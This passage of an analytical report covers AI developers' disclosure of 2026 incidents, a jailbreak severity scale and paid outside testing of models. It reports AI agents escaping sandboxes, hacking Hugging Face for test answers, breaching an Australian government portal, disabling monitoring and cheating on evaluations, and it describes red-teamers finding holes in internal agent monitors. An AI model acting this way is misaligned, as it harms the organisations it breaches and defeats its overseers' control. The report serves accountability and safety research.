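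Anthropic chose Moussouris, so her review was not fully independent, although she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. An unnamed source told Axios that hiring her might have made matters worse, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

Amazon's warning is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. Amazon sells its own models, but it has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

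Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique almost every time, so Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could stop it. But the classifier also raises more false alarms, which is the kind of drawback she predicted. Sacks had said that the problem "should be easily resolved", but the fix took Anthropic about two weeks of work with the government and other partners, and made the product worse for some legitimate users.

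The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of the safeguards on a model that another part had forced off the market. Timm and colleagues' later test for FAR.AI can't show whether the original safeguards were good enough, because it took place after Anthropic added the new classifier.

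### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the flaw was. Anthropic outlined a scale in its post of 30 June and published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

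An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
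- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops scoring, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level, for example when a flaw has no near-term fix, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A rating can therefore go out of date. One company's weak safeguards can also lower the ratings of jailbreaks found in its competitors' models, because getting a second model to help with an attack adds little if a poorly protected one already does.

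A few days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS proposed four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them closely resemble Anthropic's. The table applies both systems to the Amazon bypass, using what Anthropic and Moussouris have said about it.

| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Nothing, if weaker models really can do the same |
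| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Several vulnerabilities, but one kind of task |
| Does it work in long, multi-step tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | Probably low, since the researchers did some of the work by hand |
| How easy is it to use in an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis | Easy to prompt, with some manual work afterwards |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Very easily, since it was simple and soon public |

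Based on Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain is zero and the bypass rates CJS-0. CNAS's system has no numbers and no rule for ending an assessment early, so an assessor would have to weigh how little danger there was in what the bypass unlocked against how easily others could copy the bypass.

A small change in the first score, capability gain, could move the bypass's CJS rating from informational to a level that a company would have to act on. Anthropic reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but not how quickly or reliably they did so. If Fable 5 found them much more reliably, an assessor might score capability gain at 1 out of 4. The other three axes would then count, and at least one, discoverability, would be high. If the assessor also accepted Moussouris's view that the flaw couldn't be fixed, they would have grounds to raise the level further.

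CNAS's depth axis is useful for describing the UK institute's jailbreak, which worked on single questions but only partly on long tasks. Anthropic's scale has no obvious place for that distinction. Public information is also not enough to rate the jailbreak on Anthropic's scale, because the institute doesn't say in its summary whether other models would have given the same help.

### Developers grading their own flaws

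Anthropic lost its best product for nearly three weeks because of a jailbreak, then proposed a scale on which that jailbreak scores zero. Even if the scale is sensible, the company had an obvious interest in that score. Any developer that grades an outsider's report has the same conflict of interest, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper say developers dispute the severity of such findings.

In Anthropic's defence, there was no shared scale, so someone had to draft one. "Narrow" and "serious" had no agreed meaning. The government had no published threshold for acting either. Anthropic is writing the scale with Amazon, which reported the bypass, and with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has also asked for criticism from outside the industry.

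The rule against lowering a rating gives some protection against self-interest, but it applies only after someone has scored the capability gain. A developer that wanted a low rating could get one by setting that score to zero. Who compares the jailbroken model with other tools therefore matters more than the rule does.

CNAS would give this job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would collect reported jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and rate the danger. Depending on the rating, the government could then ask for a patch, restrict access to verified users or, in the worst cases, cut off public access. The developer would no longer control the rating, but the government was hardly neutral in June. Publishing the comparison across models, with dangerous details removed, would let others check the rating, whoever produced it.

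### What the suspension did to the incentive to disclose

Anthropic published the UK institute's unfavourable findings on the day it released the model. But in its public statements during the dispute, it said that the institute had tested the safeguards and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, without mentioning that the institute had got answers to hacking questions within hours.

The Amazon bypass is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic reports flaws promptly. The government acted within three days of the launch, before anyone could tell whether Anthropic would have published the finding on its own. By the time Anthropic gave a detailed account, it was trying to get its model back and had an incentive to explain why the flaw was minor. Because the details helped its case, their release is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do with a more damaging flaw.

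The suspension showed that a single report, possibly of a harmless jailbreak, can lead to a product being pulled from the market. Under the disclosure rule described earlier, admitting a flaw may now look riskier to other developers. The suspension could also make outsiders with a stake in a developer more hesitant to report what they find.

But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the problem. If other companies believe this, they have a reason to report flaws early and respond quickly. One case isn't enough to tell which lesson they took, and this one is unusual because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

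So far there is little public evidence that anyone uses the CJS scale beyond the companies drafting it, and helping to draft it doesn't commit a company to publishing ratings. Anthropic may have started to change its language. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same there as in the scale, that statement would still be true if the model had a jailbreak rated high.

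## How soon developers made serious incidents public in 2026

The Fable 5 dispute was a poor test of whether developers report problems promptly, but several other incidents in 2026 were better ones. In these incidents, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) got into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. In the best-documented cases, developers were running their own agents in tests or training, without the usual safeguards. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how candid developers are than of how well their products resist jailbreaks.

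### The dates

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 24 September in Australia | The Australian prime minister |
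| OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki | June, possibly earlier | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Late September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Incident involving Meta's AI | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 August, possibly 5 August | Meta |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May (unconfirmed) | Unknown | About 19 September (unconfirmed) | Wall Street Journal (unconfirmed) |

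Accounts disagree on the date of the Medicare breach. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament that put it at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California.

Much less detail is available about the other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) lists Anthropic and Meta among the companies that had made disclosures by 10 August. Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, reported that Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Only two of the seven incidents, both OpenAI's, have dates precise enough to distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure.

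### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Three days after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in which it blamed an autonomous AI system but could not name the system's owner.

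OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact a day earlier. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to cancel these and learned that it had already cancelled two while dealing with its own break-in. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

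OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover its role, and one more to announce it. Most of the delay was therefore a failure to detect the problem, though the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, makes the whole period sound like a delay in admitting its role.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

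In a separate account, OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The technical report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's handling of the JFrog bug fits the theory that developers are slower to report problems they can't patch. The agents had taken over the server through this bug, which was in software made by another company, JFrog. OpenAI reported it to JFrog on 6 July, the day after finding the damage. The agents' habit of working around their limits could not be patched in the same way, and even the leaders running the response did not hear about it. But incentives may have had little to do with this difference, because security staff have long-established customs for reporting software bugs and no comparable ones for reporting a model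 that misbehaves.

OpenAI's first statement was quick but incomplete. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the warnings from May, June and early July. A week later it added that agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI published the full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. Some of that gap was unavoidable because reconstructing the attack took time, but OpenAI's responders had dealt with the compromised server more than two weeks before the first statement.

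OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the agents' behaviour, and published their findings. It limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded all three early warnings. According to Fortune (2026), the review also did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Hugging Face was already looking for its attacker and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. The Australian government, by contrast, did not know that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got around the blocks on a public statistics portal and read files it wasn't supposed to see. The government said no personal information was involved, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

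OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. Detection took up to 54 days. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency, and the public found out 14 days after that.

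Australian officials caused some of the final delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Government staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. According to the documents, staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Keeping quiet while the owner of a system investigates is normal practice in coordinated disclosure, so OpenAI deserves little criticism for its silence during those two weeks.

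Albanese objected to the earlier wait and the way OpenAI got in touch. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him complaining that it took until 10 September "before there was any notification at all". OpenAI's email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", so it was easy to mistake for a routine tip, although it did explain that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files.

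OpenAI said it found the breach in a review of "misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour the model's developers did not intend, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It began the review after the Hugging Face attack, which explains the late detection but explains less well why another month passed before the email. OpenAI may have spent that month checking what the agent had read or working through other cases.

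The two cases are consistent with the disclosure rule described earlier, under which a developer is more likely to disclose an incident when it expects to be caught. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took about a month to tell a government that had noticed nothing. However, the attack on Hugging Face was also far more serious and possibly still under way, which would be reason enough to tell Hugging Face sooner.

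### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

Slow detection cannot explain every case in which a developer did not disclose an incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had written to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. They found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

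The posts stopped abruptly after addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers' report. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI seems to have judged that it did not need announcing. Reuters asked what the company had known and why it had waited for a press report, but got no immediate answer, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

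OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, especially in episodes that "don't look like traditional security incidents". This is a fair point, since thousands of odd posts on a forgotten wiki don't fit the usual idea of a data breach. But the site's moderators had been deleting pages since June, and knowing where the posts came from would have helped them. In mid-September, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour.

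By then OpenAI was under political pressure. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) described the agents' activity as "more sprawling and significant" than the company had previously disclosed, and mentioned reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

### Bad news that developers volunteered

Developers also published unfavourable facts that outsiders might not have found. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. In a statement published in August about incidents in tests run by outside partners, OpenAI promised clearer procedures for notifying people. In late September, OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI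 models*.

These disclosures all came after the attack on Hugging Face, when journalists and officials were already looking for similar cases. Anthropic's came nine days after OpenAI's first statement. A company that expects close scrutiny has more reason to disclose an incident before someone else does, so the disclosures are weaker evidence of what developers would do under less scrutiny. Even so, without them the public would have received this information later, or perhaps never.

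Axios reported that on 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With this rating, OpenAI acknowledged that the model is dangerous, and it restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities as a result. Customers can also infer from the rating that the model is extremely capable, so it may both help and hurt sales.

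Two later OpenAI reports had less obvious promotional value, because both weaken the company's case that it can keep its models under control. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then cited both in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Developers deciding whether to publish similar findings now have an example of such findings being used against a company. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lacked transparency and made misleading promises about safety, so staying silent might not have protected it.

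### What the law required

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI, examines this question under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically.

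Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below these thresholds.

The fourth category doesn't require harm, but an incident has to meet several conditions at once:

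- **Deception.** The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena consider this uncertain, because the agents may simply have used every means available to finish their task.
- **Setting.** The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is arguably met, since OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and had not planned an attack on a real company.
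- **Risk.** The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, because limited financial damage to one company is a long way from mass injury.

They wrote in July, when much less was known. OpenAI's October report of agents disabling monitoring seems closer to the fourth category, because it involves the developer's own oversight. The behavior would still have to meet the condition on catastrophic risk, and a developer would need to investigate to know whether it did. Arnold and Llerena object to this feature of the laws because an incident report is supposed to start the investigation.

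Even when an incident must be reported, the state laws require little more than its date and a short summary. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an authority. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reporting, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

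The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It defines these mostly by their consequences, such as death or serious damage to health or property. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that follow it have between 2 and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

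If the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI's 15-day deadline for reporting it would have passed by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. But the breach appears not to have qualified, because it injured nobody and involved getting around the blocks on a government website rather than deceiving OpenAI. Any report would have gone to California officials, who would not necessarily have told the Australian government or the public.

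The reporting deadline under SB 53 runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so the law doesn't directly address slow detection. It could even reward a company for monitoring its agents less closely. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem when reporting duties depend on risk assessments, because companies might skip the assessments or do them badly unless the law sets minimum requirements. They recommend requiring brief reports of a wider range of incidents, including those involving unreleased models, and giving agencies the power to investigate further.

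Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI had good reason to want a rule that applied to everyone because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that report voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed getting enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

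### Investigations and lawsuits

The main legal actions over these incidents rely on older and more general laws. On 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. Its inquiry covers cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

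California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published.

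Four days earlier, four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair-competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) adds two incidents that news reports attributed to Anthropic's models: a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder and access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data. No court had ruled on either complaint by the time of filing, and the allegations remain one side's account.

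Australia's inquiry is considering whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and the government plans AI safety legislation in 2027. By early December 2026, none of these actions had led to a known penalty for late or missing incident reports, so developers still have little evidence of what penalty to expect.

### Incidents that never surfaced

The table contains only incidents that somebody disclosed or discovered, probably a small fraction of the total. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about those incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the office's view that the known attacks "may just be the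 tip of the iceberg". Prosecutors have an interest in saying so, but the difference between the four OpenAI incidents in the table and the 80 claimed by the state is large, even if many of the others were minor.

Missing incidents also distort the measured delays, and the 2026 incidents with the longest delays may not be public yet. Suppose ten incidents happen in June, and developers disclose five after one month and the other five after a year. Someone counting in December would find five incidents with an average delay of one month, when the true average for all ten is six and a half months.

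Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI has the most entries partly because it searched billions of old runs and told some of the organisations affected. A developer that never searched its records would have fewer entries and look safer. No Chinese developer appears in the table, which may reflect what outsiders can see more than how Chinese models behave.

An outside reviewer could estimate the number of missing incidents by examining a random sample of the company's records, including runs that raised no alarm. The review by METR and Redwood Research was not designed for this. It covered a single week, which OpenAI chose because it already knew something had gone wrong.

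## Paid testing by outsiders before release

As with the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, the developer largely sets the terms of testing before release. It usually picks the testers, decides what they can see and has a say in what they publish. The main advantage of testing at this stage is that the developer can still fix a flaw or delay the launch.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) suggests that outside testers can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. Its members use them "where appropriate", so outside testing remains optional.

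Some of these outsiders assess models without attacking their safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. Independent laboratories measure what a model can do, reviewers check OpenAI's own methods, and subject experts try realistic tasks and score how useful the answers are. OpenAI distinguishes the experts' work from red-teaming. A system card can therefore list many outside testers even if few of them tried to break the model's safeguards.

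### The terms of an engagement

By default, OpenAI gives assessors the version of the model that it plans to release. It grants deeper access, including to "helpful-only" versions that answer any request, when it thinks the question requires it. For a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering. It also answered a questionnaire about risk.

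To judge a safeguard, testers need access to the model both with and without it. If a protected model fails to explain how to make a toxin, the safeguard may have worked, or the model may lack the information. Testing an unprotected copy shows which is true. The model's chain of thought can also reveal sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test.

The time allowed for testing varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and met the company roughly weekly, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, so the institute had more than two months. The institute's testing of Claude Fable 5 was rushed and still unfinished when the model launched.

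OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline on principle. The company says payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a tester may still worry that unfavorable findings will jeopardize the next contract.

All of these assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement. In one contract that OpenAI has published in part, the confidential material includes the tester's work product and the terms of the contract. The tester may publish non-commercial research that contains nothing confidential, but only with OpenAI's written approval.

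The same contract makes it hard to publish results about versions that are never released. Whatever a tester learns from a model is confidential if the public can't use that version on the planned publication date. This restriction ends at launch for the final version, but it may never end for an early snapshot or a copy without safeguards. A tester who broke an early version would still need OpenAI's permission to describe the result, even if the released model had the same weakness.

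Another OpenAI contract is looser. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from the public version. They could therefore repeat a test after launch and publish the results.

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published approval clause doesn't limit refusals to those two grounds. METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation opens with a note that OpenAI's "comms and legal team" had to approve the text. METR put the same note on its November 2025 report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributes the requirement to the sensitive information it received, but a communications team's job also includes protecting the company's image.

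The public may not know that a test is under way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and that they use codenames. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it also keeps outsiders unsure whether a result exists. In Dye's model of disclosure, that uncertainty is what lets a developer hide bad news.

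If testers find a problem, the developer can fix it and ask them to try again, as OpenAI and the UK institute did repeatedly. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the model's worst-case dangers. It then published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Readers can learn more from such a list than from a statement that experts were consulted.

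The developer then writes the system card, which usually summarizes the outside testers' work. Testers may publish a fuller account, but by then most readers will have seen the developer's version.

### Who pays the testers

| Tester | Type and funding | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body, paid for by taxpayers | Relies on developers to grant access voluntarily |
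| US CAISI | Government body, paid for by taxpayers | Belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5 |
| METR | Non-profit, funded by donations | Gets free use of developers' models |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit | Tests models before release for companies it also ranks |
| Gray Swan | Private firm, paid mostly by AI developers | A co-founder sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Irregular | Private firm | Has assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI |

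Gray Swan has the closest ties to the developers. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translation of a Forbes article, reports that the company has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, and that 11 system cards mention it. OpenAI became its first customer less than a month after Gray Swan started. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee, which oversees major launches.

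Kolter therefore helps supervise launches by one of his own company's customers. A harsh test result could make a launch harder to approve, and losing a customer could cost his company money. Gray Swan also sells software that filters a model's inputs and outputs, so it has a commercial reason to find weaknesses too. These interests don't mean that Gray Swan softens its tests. In a recent set of its tests, Google's models resisted prompt injection better than OpenAI's. But a reader of an OpenAI system card that cites Gray Swan should know about the connection.

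Government testers need developers' cooperation, though not their money. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A government can also have political reasons to find a model safe or dangerous. The US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, forced Fable 5 off the market during a wider feud between the administration and Anthropic.

METR has gone furthest in refusing money. It takes no funding from AI companies and bars donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free model access. It can afford to refuse this money because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The UK institute is one of its donors, so the two don't provide entirely separate outside opinions.

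Even so, METR admits to holding back. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it lists several concessions:

- Any company could leave without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its information.
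- Companies could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A company's option to withdraw silently matters most for readers, because they can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for publishing these details because few testers do.

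METR has good relationships with developers but has still criticised one in public. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and how the company framed its questions.

METR has become more independent since 2023, though unevenly. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under NDA and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and the work should not count as an audit. By early 2026, METR could publish an industry-wide report without approval. But that June, it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's usual terms again.

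### What the testing has changed

There is reasonable evidence that outside testers find flaws that developers have missed, and that developers fix some of them. OpenAI says its work with the UK institute led to improvements in its monitoring, product settings and enforcement. CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent around its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI says it fixed both within one business day. Both accounts of the improvements come from OpenAI, and the speed of the ChatGPT Agent fixes suggests that the vulnerabilities were closer to ordinary bugs than to jailbreaks.

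Outsiders have also found flaws within weeks. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had found "several novel vulnerabilities" during three weeks of attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. These systems monitor agents inside the company rather than stop customers from misusing a product, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. They suggest, however, that a small team with good access can find problems quickly.

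Outside reviewers can also improve a developer's documents. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, then produced a revised version on 3 March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and said it expected the public report to change to match the revised one. Readers who see only the final text can't tell what the reviewers corrected.

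A finding doesn't always delay a launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing about the UK institute's partial jailbreak, which it disclosed in the system card.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after its own staff and outside testers had seen it cheat on tasks. The cheating was so common that METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed the behaviour. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have noticed them without writing that down, in which case its good behaviour would be harder to trust.

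Testers may also publish important results only after a model's launch. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported that the model attacked software suppliers in simulations without being asked to. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version with its cybersecurity classifiers switched off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

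The overall effect of outside testing on danger is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish how many flaws each tester reported, how many they fixed and how many remained at launch. A system card can therefore describe a tester who found 20 flaws in the same way as one who found none.

### Why hours of testing are weak evidence

Developers more often publish the number of hours that testers spent without success. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic cited thousands of hours, a total that combined testing by the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and its own teams. The UK institute needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions.

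Suppose testers attack a model for 3,000 hours and find no jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, readers could be 95% confident that finding one takes more than 1,000 hours on average. If the average were 1,000 hours or less, the chance of 3,000 fruitless hours would be at most e^−3, or about 5%. But if beginners with no realistic chance of success worked 2,900 of those hours and experts only 100, the same calculation implies only that experts need more than about 33 hours on average.

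How the testers divide up their hours also matters. If a jailbreak takes an expert 40 hours of continuous work, one expert with a full working week might find it, while 100 experts who each give up after 30 hours will spend 3,000 hours and find nothing.

Testers' access can change the result just as much. Testers who attack a stand-in for the final model may miss a weakness that only the final model has. Inside information may let testers find in a day what would take a customer months. The choice of attack also matters, and in November 2026 UK AISI published a case study on how it can make tests of monitoring systems misleading.

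A useful report would therefore give the number of testers, their experience, the longest time any one team spent, which version of the model they attacked, what access they had and what counted as success. Without these details, readers learn little from "thousands of hours" except that the developer spent money on testing.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing how inspectors are paid changes what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

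The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one.
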